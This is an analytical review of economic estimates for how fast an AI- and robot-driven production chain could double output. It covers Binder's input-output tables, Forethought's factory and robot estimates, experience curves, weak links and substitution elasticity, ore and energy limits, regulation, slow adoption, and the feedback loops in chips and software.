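Another change is to build cheaper machines that don't last as long. Suppose one machine costs $100 and lasts 30 years, and another costs $70, lasts ten years and makes the same product. At 5% interest, the durable machine costs about $5 a year in interest and $3.30 in wear, or $8.30. The cheap one costs $3.50 in interest and $7 in wear, or $10.50, so a company today would buy the durable one. In an economy where capital could earn 80% a year, the durable machine would cost $83 a year and the cheap one $63. Nobody knows how much cheaper most equipment could become, which weakens this argument. An AI model, Claude, supplied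 Binder's limits for each kind of equipment, and no measurements support them.

Older American factories used more workers but fewer machines for the same output, which would be a good trade if robots made labour cheap. A steel mill from 1947 might need 50 workers where a modern one needs five, but it ties up less capital per ton. The von Neumann growth rate of the American economy, calculated from each year's own tables, has more than halved since 1947. Binder's model could use methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017 for 97 products that he could compare across the years, and it used the oldest tables for much of heavy industry. Together with the other changes, this brings the rate to between 1.7 and 1.8.

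Old methods work better for some products than for others. A ton of aluminium from 1947 is close to a ton from 2017, and Binder compares such goods by weight. He compares many machines by their inflation-adjusted value, which depends on how well statisticians have accounted for 30 years of improvements. None of the old methods could make an AI chip. When he uses only the products he can compare most reliably and removes the costs that exist for people, the rate is 1.12, which gives a doubling time of seven and a half months.

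These estimates also assume that builders need no permits and match the fastest construction times on record. For a 2017-style economy, a doubling time of about a year seems reasonable. Four months is much more speculative, since it requires several uncertain improvements to work together, and even a few months of delay would lengthen it substantially.

### The first doubling takes longer

All these figures describe an economy that already has the right mix of factories. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine tools, so it would have to change first. A simple model shows how long this might take. Suppose investors put a share *s* of today's annual output *Y* into automated factories, and the factories reinvest everything they make. The factories' capital *K* then grows by *gK* + *sY* a year. Starting from nothing, it reaches

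*K* = (*sY* / *g*) × (e^(*gt*) − 1)

after *t* years. If the factories need *k* dollars of capital for each dollar of annual output, they produce as much as the old economy when *K* = *kY*. Total output has then doubled, and solving for the time gives

*t* = (1 / *g*) × ln(1 + *gk* / *s*)

The United States puts about 13% of its output into buildings, equipment and housing, and has about $3 of capital per dollar of annual output. With *s* = 0.13, *k* = 3 and *g* = 0.6, the first doubling takes 4.5 years. The next takes 1.8 years, because by then most of the automated factories' growth comes from reinvesting their own output. Even if investors put in a thousandth of output instead of 13%, the first doubling would take only 12 or 13 years.

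Two of these inputs are questionable, but correcting them would move the answer in opposite directions. The $3 of capital includes houses and offices. Factories that can grow by 60% a year must make at least 60 cents of output per dollar of capital, so *k* can't be more than about 1.7, and the first doubling would take 3.6 years or less. But investors couldn't redirect the whole 13% without letting existing roads, machines and houses fall apart. With 5% and the lower value of *k*, the answer is about five years.

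Binder also modelled the change industry by industry, with 71 sectors and in less detail than before. In the model, a planner decides each year what to build and must keep consumption at today's level. The planner's best strategy is to build machinery and metal plants first, even if the final goal is something else. Machinery output doubles within months because it starts small. Energy output grows the slowest among the important sectors, since it is already large and power plants need a lot of capital. It is also a good measure of the size of the whole economy, because everything uses energy.

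In this model, energy output doubles in about 2.4 years if factories run around the clock and start work as soon as they are built. With realistic construction delays, Binder finds that the first doubling takes about four years and the second takes another two. If people save only 30% of their income and the average delay is a year, the first doubling takes nearly seven years. The number of robots reaches about 20 million in the fourth year, which fits reasonably well with Denain and Rivière's estimate that factories could be making 5–10 million humanoids a year three years after a sudden rise in demand.

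A real economy would probably be slower than the planner at first, because the planner starts with robots that can do every job and knows exactly which factories the economy will need. But if robots improve gradually, companies may have built many of the machine shops and power plants before the last jobs are automated, which would make the first doubling after full automation come sooner.

### Estimates from factories and robots

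In their Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar estimated the doubling time in two simpler ways. The first compares what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value to their materials in 2022, using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note misprints both figures as billions.) At that rate, factories would take about two years to produce their own value. Human labour is about half of the cost, which makes the estimate too optimistic, but they think that running factories day and night would more than make up for this. They also guess that AI management could make factories two to four times as productive, which brings their estimate of the doubling time to a year or less.

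If the new factories also made factories, compounding would further shorten the two years to about 1.4, even without better management. The larger problem is that the calculation leaves out other industries' capital. A carmaker's value added excludes the electricity it buys, so the $5.4 trillion doesn't include the power plant. A self-reproducing chain would have to double its power plants too, and input-output tables include them.

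Their second method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

Robots can't double that quickly, because a robot's price covers only a small part of the factory's cost. Suppose $10,000 of the price goes toward a factory that makes robots for ten years. If the number of robots has to double within a year, the factory has to pay for itself in one year instead of ten, so its share of the cost rises to about $100,000 per robot. Building a factory in a few weeks would also be extremely expensive, if anyone could do it. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that these problems raise the doubling time to one or two years. Cheap AI engineers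 and managers might then halve the cost of a robot and bring the doubling time back to about a year.

They put less weight on this method, which gives a doubling time of around a year in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix. For comparison, the number of robots in the world last took six years to double, and production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has doubled about every two years when demand was strong. People still did most of the work in those industries, and nobody reinvested all the output.

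These estimates should count as less than three separate pieces of evidence for a one-year doubling. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting the factory method, which uses the same kind of American government data as his tables. The robot method uses different data but needs the largest corrections. Premise 4 looks plausible for ordinary heavy industry, with a doubling time of one to two years after a slower start. For a chain centred on chips, two years or somewhat more seems a better guess, unless AI finds a much faster way to build fabs.

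### Experience curves

All of these estimates hold technology roughly constant. In practice, products usually get cheaper as companies make more of them, and an *experience curve* describes how fast. If each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%, the cost halves after about three doublings, because 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is about 0.5. Forethought collected figures for several industries:

| Industry | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
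|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots | 1 |

Davidson and Hadshar reason that if robots cost half as much to make, the same robots and factories can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. They expect the cost to halve after one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it took three doublings, and each of those took a year, the next three would take six months each.

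Some of the figures are weak. The robot figure comes from ARK Invest, an investment firm that doesn't publish its data. A reader of Forethought's note questioned the chip figure of 0.2, because the usual estimate is that cost falls 20–30% with each doubling of production, so halving it takes two to three doublings. The 0.2 comes from a study that counts research spending instead of chips made, and the same study supplied the figure for the whole economy. The study may still be useful if research on robots grows as fast as the number of robots, as Davidson and Hadshar assume.

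Construction delays are a bigger problem for the argument. Halving the cost of every machine and building would double *a* in the delay formula, but with a two-year delay this would raise the growth rate by only 44%. For the growth rate to double, the delays would also have to halve. Experience makes builders faster, as TSMC expects in Arizona, but cost figures don't measure how much. Robots are also only one part of the chain, so if they became ten times cheaper and power plants didn't, power plants would soon limit how fast the chain could grow.

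Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge this last problem when they extend the curves to their limit. They estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots that used as little energy as people do, a billion times the number built so far. Starting from a doubling time of one year, the experience curves give a final doubling time of a few days in the cautious case, a few hours in the middle case and less than a second in the fastest case. No factory could assemble a robot in less than a second, so the curves must stop applying long before that point.

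### Flies, algae and the fastest possible doubling

Another way to guess the maximum speed is to look at how fast living things reproduce. Some bacteria double within hours. A fruit fly grows from egg to adult in a week and can then lay up to 100 eggs a day, so in ideal conditions a fly population can double in a day or so. Rats take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar use these cases to suggest that robot populations could eventually double in days or weeks, which they call an upper bound on the speed.

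One reader objected that evolution doesn't set upper bounds, since nobody would expect the cheetah to be the fastest possible machine. This is a good point, because living things can only show that a speed is possible. But flies have a much easier task than factories, which have to make lathes, power lines and chips out of rock. Flies eat food that other organisms have made, so their closure is low in the previous section's terms, and they only have to make more flies.

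Another reader pointed out that a factory running on solar power can't double faster than its panels can collect the energy to make new panels. This time, called the *energy payback time*, is about a year for today's panels. If it is *P* years, an energy system growing at rate *g* must spend a share *gP* of its output on building more of itself. The share can't exceed 100%, so *g* can't exceed 1 / *P*.

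*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that with current technology and an all-solar electricity supply, power generation has a payback time of 1.6 years, which limits growth to 0.64 a year. The economy as a whole could grow at 0.48 a year and double in about 17 months. With today's mix of fuels, the same calculation gives a growth rate of 1.15 a year and a doubling time of about seven months, but carbon emissions would be enormous.

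Binder then looks for the lightest solar power system that could work. Its panels are plastic sheets that weigh about 100 grams per square metre and last one year instead of 25. Robots roll them out on the ground and staple them down. Iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into iron, supply power at night, and aluminium cables carry the power 1,000 kilometres. The system would generate as much energy as it took to make in about ten days. After accounting for construction time and the factories that make the system, Binder estimates that it could double in 16 days at best.

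This shows that energy alone doesn't rule out very fast growth, but the design depends on parts that aren't ready. The panels need a type of solar cell that no one yet makes at scale, and researchers have tested one of the battery's catalysts for only a few hundred hours. Some algae double much faster, every couple of hours on sunlight, but they can't generate electricity or send energy over long distances, so they couldn't power an industrial economy.

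Even if energy were free, the economy in Binder's tables would grow at a rate of 1.5 a year instead of 1.15, because machine tools and steel would then limit it. He thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up with much faster growth. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have longer supply chains and are much harder to estimate from basic physics.

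## Human tasks, materials and rules that could slow expansion

A production chain that could double every two years would still need permits, ore and some human work, and robots can't increase the supply of all three. Premise 5 is that none of them limits the chain to today's pace of growth. Economists have studied human work the most of these limits, and how much it would slow expansion depends heavily on whether people who lose one job can move to another.

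### Weak links

A *weak link* is a task that machines can't take over or speed up, and that therefore limits everything that depends on it. A hundred extra robots won't finish a building sooner if they have to wait for the only qualified electrician. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In their model, the tasks people still do can hold back growth even after machines have taken over most others. Growth can still become explosive if AI does all the work of producing both goods and new ideas. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI developers to how seriously each side takes weak links.

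How much a weak link matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, *S*, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When *S* is close to 0, tasks are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are useless without matching right ones. When *S* is 1 or more, an unlimited amount of one task would give unlimited output, even if the others stayed fixed. The weak-link argument assumes that *S* is well below 1.

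In the usual formula, output is

*Y* = (average of *Y*ᵢ^*r*)^(1/*r*), with *r* = (*S* − 1) / *S*

where *Y*ᵢ is the amount of task *i*. Below *S* = 1, *r* is negative, so a task in huge supply adds almost nothing to the average and the scarce tasks determine output.

Suppose every *Y*ᵢ starts at 1, all costs are wages, and AI then makes free the tasks that account for 95% of costs. Those tasks drop out of the average, leaving 0.05 of it. If the people doing the remaining tasks continue as before, output rises to 0.05^(−*S*/(1 − *S*)). If the freed workers move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 20 times as much labour, and output is 20 times higher again, or 0.05^(−1/(1 − *S*)).

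| *S* | Remaining workers stay put | Freed workers move |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | No gain | 20-fold |
| 0.25 | 2.7-fold | 54-fold |
| 0.3 | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 400-fold |

This choice explains part of the gap between two papers' results. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses the formula without movement to calculate what happens if people always keep 5% of tasks, with *S* set at 0.3. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lets all inputs move and finds that output rises 100-fold if people keep 10% of tasks and *S* is 0.5. Without movement, the same numbers give only a tenfold rise.

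Nobody knows *S* very well. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour as a whole in the American economy. That is probably higher than *S*, the elasticity between tasks, because companies can also respond to expensive labour by giving more tasks to machines.

Treating the automated tasks as free also overstates the gain in output. In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million AI workers, each with the computing power of a human brain. If machines multiplied the automated work by 20 instead of making it free, output at *S* = 0.5 would rise about tenfold if workers stayed in their current tasks and 20-fold if they moved to the tasks that machines couldn't do.

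### Could workers move fast enough?

In reply to the weak-link argument, Binder argues that if people must still do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, because workers freed from the other 19 can move to that one. This is the case in the table where *S* is close to 0 and workers move. If they didn't move, the same economy wouldn't grow at all, so his reply depends on whether the freed workers can learn the remaining jobs. He also expects those jobs to be automated by the time the machine economy has grown 20-fold, which is plausible but is a forecast about technology.

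A 20-fold increase takes 4.3 doublings. If the first takes four years, the second two, and later ones 1.2 years each, in line with Binder's estimates, the whole increase takes about nine years. The number of people doing the remaining work would have to grow by about 40% a year throughout.

People can learn some jobs in days, such as picking up parts that a robot has dropped, but American electricians usually spend four or five years as apprentices. If training takes four years and each electrician can teach one apprentice at a time, the number of electricians doubles every four years, and a 20-fold increase takes 17 years. With three apprentices each, it takes a little under nine years, which is just fast enough. Apprentices do useful work before they finish, and AI advice could shorten the training.

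It would be much harder to train more of the people who polish mirrors at Zeiss or who get new fab processes running. There are few of them to teach others, and much of what they know isn't written down. So Binder's reply seems right for most construction and factory labour, but doubtful for the specialists that chip production depends on. The best hope for replacing these specialists is that AI learns their jobs itself, and developers have a strong reason to start with those jobs because the specialists are few and valuable.

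### GDP and factory output can diverge

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for decades, including helping a patient with dementia through the night, running a kindergarten class, playing professional sport, negotiating a delicate deal and rewiring a renovated building. Only the last two have much to do with making chips or robots. Binder accepts that human services will become expensive compared with manufactured goods, but points out that this doesn't stop factories from multiplying. If people spent most of their income on nurses and teachers, GDP could grow slowly while steel output, which is the kind of growth Premise 5 is about, doubled every year.

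This makes some of the most striking weak-link results less relevant than they seem. Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinitely productive software would raise American GDP by only about 2% at *S* = 0.5, because software is about 2% of the economy. If AI did half of all paid work with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by less than 20% at *S* = 0.3. Both calculations hold everything else fixed, including the number of machines, while the argument for an industrial explosion is mainly about what happens when that number can grow.

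Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, with workers free to move and machines taking over more tasks each year. They estimate that since 1950 machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If that continues, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth is close to 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential task.

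Even the faster simulation is slow compared with the industrial explosion, mostly because machines take over tasks slowly. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. In the faster simulation, that share initially shrinks by 4% a year. At that rate it would take 33 years to reach Binder's figure of 5%, although the decline speeds up in the model. The model also holds investment at 20% of output, which rules out the investment boom that Binder expects.

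The historical estimates behind the simulations are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, which they call a "heroic measurement". If automation actually happened half as fast as estimated, their minimum estimate of the machines' yearly advantage falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because it expects automation to come earlier than in the paper it discusses. The fastest scenario in that version of the paper has growth of 13%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes Charles Jones as expecting AI's abilities to keep improving very rapidly but add only modestly to growth in the medium term. Much of this dispute is therefore about when machines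 will be able to do the remaining jobs, which premise 2 covers. An economist convinced that robots could do 95% of factory work in 2030 would have to abandon the slow simulation, whatever the value of *S*.

### More code than finished software

Software is the best place to look for weak links today because AI already does so much of the work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Their commits (saved batches of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and their releases (packaged versions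 meant for users) by only 30%.

The gains shrink at each step because people still review the code, decide what to build and prepare it for users. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. They also found that the number of new apps had risen overall across four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of the new apps was no higher than for earlier cohorts. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them.

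This is good evidence that weak links exist, but weaker evidence about how long they last. Verkor's team met the same problem in chip design, where human review became the main bottleneck. Companies had only just started using the newest agents, and few had yet moved programmers from writing code to reviewing it, so the 0.25 probably describes companies that hadn't adjusted. A count of releases also misses improvements within each release. The study leaves out software that companies write for internal use, which is mostly what a factory would need.

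### Ore and oil

As industry expands, it uses up the best mines first. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates the effect by raising the capital that mines and wells need for each unit they produce. Without any increase, the modeled economy grows at a continuous rate of 0.79 a year.

| Capital needed per unit | Copper, nickel, lead and zinc only | Oil and gas only | All mining and drilling |
|---|---|---|---|
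| 2 times today's | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 5 times | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 10 times | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.32 |

Metals would barely slow expansion, because mining is a small part of the economy. Binder thinks copper and similar metals would realistically require two to three times as much capital over the first several doublings, and iron one and a half times as much. Together, these increases would lower the growth rate by about 0.02.

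Copper shows how extraction costs rise as richer ores run out. Copper ore contained about 2% metal in 1900 and about 0.5% now. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and machines would take roughly as much copper as people have mined in all of history. Binder estimates that miners would then be working ore with 0.37% copper, or 0.15% if the economy grew tenfold. Below about 0.1%, the copper no longer forms separate grains that a mill can sort out, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Before that point, manufacturers would switch to aluminium for most wiring. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current, but weighs half as much.

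Some rarer metals have worse substitutes. Dysprosium keeps the strong magnets in electric motors working at high temperatures, and it occurs mixed with other rare earths. To get enough of it, an economy with many more motors might have to process 50 to 100 tonnes of other metals for each tonne of dysprosium and throw most of them away. These estimates are rough because they come from appendices that Binder wrote with a lot of help from AI and calls less polished than the rest.

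Oil would run short much sooner. The world has extracted about 1.6 trillion barrels, and about 1.5 trillion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that a third of the oil burned so far went into making the buildings and machines that exist today, so he says building an economy four times as large would largely exhaust the reserves. The appendix gives a more pessimistic estimate that includes the fuel everyone would burn in the meantime. By that estimate, each additional economy of today's size would take 700 billion to 1 trillion barrels, and the remaining oil would run out when the economy was about two and a half to three times as large as now. Natural gas would last until it was eight to ten times as large. Coal could last far longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate.

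### An all-electric economy

The alternative is to run nearly everything on electricity from the sun or from nuclear reactors. *The AI Industrial Explosion* replaces the fuel each industry buys with electricity, using one unit of electrical energy for every three of fuel because motors waste less than engines. At costs projected for 2030, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power (a doubling time of about 1.4 years) and to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage (about 1.5 years). The solar figure is optimistic because factories running through the night would need more than four hours of storage. Neither figure includes construction delays or consumption. In his article for general readers, Binder says that an all-electric economy would double in closer to two years than one.

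Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that there is enough land and sunlight for output to grow about 100-fold, even with no gains in efficiency. They estimate that towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5% of the world's habitable land, and that the sunlight reaching Earth carries roughly a thousand times as much energy as people use. At 30% a year, their threshold for "explosive" growth, a 100-fold increase would take nearly 18 years.

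Forethought guesses that resources won't be the limit, because better mining, substitutes and efficiency have always got around shortages before. A reader objected that people spent most of history at the Malthusian limit, where population grows until land can barely feed it. Shortages haven't always been overcome, as the reader says, but fertile land was hard to replace when most people farmed, whereas a factory can use aluminium instead of copper. Erdil and Besiroglu also consider limits that nobody has thought of. Growth has sped up by a factor of about 30 since agriculture began and has met one major new limit in that time, the rate at which population can grow. Simple extrapolation gives a 40% chance of meeting another before growth speeds up tenfold. They think the true chance is much lower, but one case is too little evidence to tell.

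These limits would slow the later doublings, after the whole economy had grown several times over. They would not stop a single developer from starting a production chain, because the chain would use a tiny share of the world's copper and oil.

### Permits and bans

Rules can slow a production chain by delaying each factory or by capping how many are approved, but only a cap changes the chain's long-run growth rate. If every factory has to wait a year for a permit, an owner who applies today for next year's sites loses a year at the start but can then double the number of factories as fast as before. If the permit office can only approve 50 factories a year, the number grows by at most 50 a year, however many robots are available to build them. The officials are then a weak link like any other, and AI can't replace them if the law requires a person to sign each permit.

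Moorhouse summarises Binder's result as annual doubling even with heavy regulation. That is reasonable for rules whose costs already appear in the 2017 tables, such as pollution filters and safety inspections. It doesn't cover limits on how many factories anyone may build, or refusals to permit a factory at all. The angry public hearing in Texas over Terafab was about one complex, and an industry that doubled every year or two would need many more sites, where neighbours could also object.

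Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that governments might also restrict the AI itself by limiting very large training runs, banning AI from certain jobs unless a person supervises it, or using copyright law to keep data out of training. Companies might choose to keep people in charge if they couldn't trust AI to do what they wanted. In the weak-link formula, a task reserved for people has the same effect as one that machines can't do. If people kept a quarter of all tasks and *S* was one-third, output would rise only eightfold, even with workers free to move. Spread over more than eight years, that is less than 30% growth a year.

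Erdil and Besiroglu still think it unlikely that regulation would prevent explosive growth. Their best precedent is England, which banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, people smuggled out machines and drawings, workers left illegally, and Parliament eventually lifted the bans. Binder similarly argues that if one American state banned the robots, the factories would go to a neighboring state. If the United States held back and China didn't, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to permanently prevent every other country from going ahead, while the possible profits kept growing.

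This is a strong argument that a ban on robot factories would eventually fail somewhere. It is weaker for advanced chips, because nobody could smuggle out ASML's whole supply chain the way a skilled mechanic could carry the design of a spinning machine in his head. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China, which still has only a prototype of its own. So a few governments can hold back a rival's chip production for years if they agree with each other. But the case also supports Binder, because the ban gave China a powerful reason to build its own machines.

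Competition between states could speed up domestic expansion. A government that fears falling behind might waive permits for fabs and power plants, as many governments have done in wartime. The slowest expansion would probably require the United States, China and the few countries that make the essential equipment to cooperate.

### Who would buy the output?

Expansion could also slow if people don't want any more of what the factories make. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which leaves room for at least three doublings. He adds that cheap production would create demand for things few people can afford now, such as custom-built mansions.

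The harder problem is that people who lost their wages to robots couldn't buy mansions unless they owned shares in the factories or received money from the government. But most of what a fast-growing production chain makes is sold to other factories or used by its owner, so demand for it doesn't immediately depend on household income. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, and the goods left for people would double at the same pace. States that feared each other could also buy practically unlimited quantities of weapons.

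An AI developer's production chain is more exposed to weak demand because it mostly makes one product, computing power. If computing power doubled every year and customers found no use for the extra AI work, investors would stop paying for fabs. Concern about weak demand already makes TSMC expand more slowly than its customers would like.

Erdil and Besiroglu also discuss whether people would insist on goods made by humans. That could matter for restaurants and live music, but few buyers would care who made a data centre's transformer. They also consider whether statistics might miss some of the growth and whether research might become harder than expected. Statistical errors wouldn't change how much steel existed, and harder research wouldn't stop growth that comes from copying known machines. In their simplest model, which includes no new inventions, output can grow by 30% a year if an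 AI worker needs $15,000 of computing hardware and the economy invests a fifth of its income. This estimate leaves out the price of robot bodies and doesn't hold at the higher estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain.

### Slow adoption

A factory owner who knows that a robot can do a job may still take years to use it, because they have to redesign the line, retrain the staff, satisfy the insurers and find out what breaks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make this kind of delay central to their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They regard advanced AI as a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think social change will be "bottlenecked by the speed of human and organizational change" more than by AI's abilities. They place themselves between people who believe superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and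 people who want technology to fit existing institutions.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may find new drugs much faster, but they agree that clinical trials will still take years. They say the analysis should then ask whether trials could be made faster without becoming less safe. They want institutions to change, and they don't treat today's delays as permanent. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had produced. Charles Jones makes the related point in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers invert matrices at great speed, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. The equivalent in a production chain would be deciding where to build, which supplier to trust and which unproven process to commit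 to.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan don't estimate how many years any of this would add for factories. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argued that in safety-critical fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. This is a reasonable expectation for nuclear plants and the electricity grid, but less so for a robot factory, because the owner mostly risks its own money and products. A developer that owned several steps of the chain could also change them all without persuading a customer.

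Matt Clancy, an economist who debates Besiroglu in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, observes that earlier transformative technologies did not bring explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that China sustained growth of around 10% a year and reached about 15% at its peak, so 30% would be only double that peak. But China was copying factories that already existed elsewhere, and hundreds of millions of people were ready to leave farms to work in them. Binder answers that no earlier technology let anyone manufacture workers. This is a good reason to expect faster growth, but it doesn't show how soon that growth would start.

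Slow automation could spread growth over so many years that it no longer looked explosive. If output rose 10,000-fold over 80 years, it would grow by about 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think 30 to 40 years is the slowest plausible path from AI's first noticeable effect on growth to full automation. They point out that even a steady pace of automation wouldn't produce steady growth. Removing the last bottlenecks brings the largest gains because they hold back everything else, so decades of ordinary growth could end in a few very fast years. They put the chance of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about one-half, and warn against treating the objections as independent, because many of them depend on the same unknown *S*.

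Binder argues that slow adoption can only delay an industrial explosion. He says companies could take on AI workers much as they hire skilled staff, and that people adopted generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. Since nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, he calls a few years of delay a rounding error. That is fair for forecasting the date of the explosion, but takeoff speed is measured from when AI reaches roughly human level. Binder estimates that the first doubling would take about four years from that point, so a five-year delay from permits, retraining and cautious managers would more than double the time it takes.

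## What the production chain does to takeoff speed

Premise 6 is that more and better hardware makes AI more capable, whether developers use it to train better models or to run more copies. The clearest evidence about training comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. After 2023, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses an estimate that 46% of this growth came from better algorithms and the rest from more computing power. On that estimate, the time horizon would have doubled only every nine and a half months if computing power had stayed fixed. The share from algorithms could be anywhere from 31% to 71%, and the two causes are hard to separate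 because developers find better algorithms by running experiments on chips.

Running more copies helps less, because extra copies are useful mainly for work the model can already do. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research institute GovAI, notes that standard growth models treat enough weak researchers as equal to one strong researcher. But it is hard to believe that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Todd adds that extra copies eventually stop being worth their cost, perhaps when everyone already has 100 AI experts checking every small decision.

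The philosopher Toby Ord raises a further doubt in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, so even unlimited computing power might not make today's kind of AI good at tasks a computer can't grade. Premise 6 is therefore well supported for coding and mathematics, but less so for decisions such as which unproven chip process to build a factory around.

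### When a feedback loop accelerates

A feedback loop accelerates if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output. Let *r* be the number of times output doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on AI software and, in one year, does as much as had ever been done before. If *r* is 2, the software becomes four times as efficient, so the same chips can run four times as many AI researchers. Doubling the total research effort again requires twice as much work, but they finish it in six months. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes a year. If *r* is 0.5, there are 1.4 times as many researchers, and the next doubling takes 1.4 years.

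In their paper for Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give rough probabilities that each loop would accelerate once AI had taken over the work. They set aside human obstacles such as regulation and conflict. They also estimate how much each loop could increase effective compute before it reached physical limits.

| What AI has taken over | Chance of acceleration | Room to grow, in orders of magnitude |
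|---|---|---|
| Software research | 50% | 12 |
| Chip technology research | 65% | 6 |
| Chip production | 80% | 5 |
| Software and chip technology research | 75% | 18 |
| All three | 90% | 23 |

The estimate for chip technology starts from a very good historical record. Between 1971 and 2011, according to Todd, investment in semiconductors grew 18-fold and the computing power of a chip grew a million-fold. That is 4.2 doublings of investment and 20 of computing power, or nearly five for each one. (Todd calls this a fivefold increase, but nearly five doublings is about 27-fold.)

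Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill still give this loop only a 65% chance, because AI would double the thinking but not the laboratories, and because progress should get harder near physical limits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) offers a way to estimate the first effect. Labour accounts for about 70% of spending on research and development, so in a simple model, doubling only the thinking multiplies research effort by 2^0.7, or about 1.6. Nearly five doublings of computing power then become a little over three, still well above one.

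This model is generous because it lets more thinking make up for missing equipment without limit. But with returns of nearly five, each doubling of thinking would only have to raise research effort by about 16% for the chip technology loop to accelerate. AI could probably achieve that at first by choosing better experiments, but perhaps not after several doublings with the same laboratories.

Chip production has the highest chance of the three because doubling the robots and factories doubles output even without new inventions. That puts *r* at about 1, and any improvement in the robots raises it. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why this makes the case for self-improvement stronger in industry than in software. Scarce ore could lower *r* below 1, though the effect looks small for the first several doublings.

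Loops that are too weak to accelerate alone can accelerate together. If *r* is 0.6 for software and 0.6 for chip technology, doubling the research effort in both fields raises effective compute by 1.2 doublings. The combined probabilities are still lower than they would be if the loops were independent. Independence would give an 82.5% chance that at least one of the two research loops accelerates, so the authors' estimate of 75% implies that they expect some of the same problems to affect both.

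*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to a whole economy. Discoveries in one industry help research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In the paper's simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of research in other sectors, and growth still becomes infinite within six years. Weak links don't prevent this if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. However, Ord's work shows that "infinite" needs to be interpreted carefully.

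### Where the physical limits come from

The limits in the table come from Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note. For software, it compares AI with the human brain. A person's lifetime learning takes about 10^24 operations, and the note assumes that training the first AI as good as top human experts would take 10^29. Matching the brain's efficiency would save five orders of magnitude of compute. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's might save another four to ten, for a total of 9–15, with a midpoint of 12. This is the least certain of the three limits because nobody has good evidence about how far the brain is from the best possible learner.

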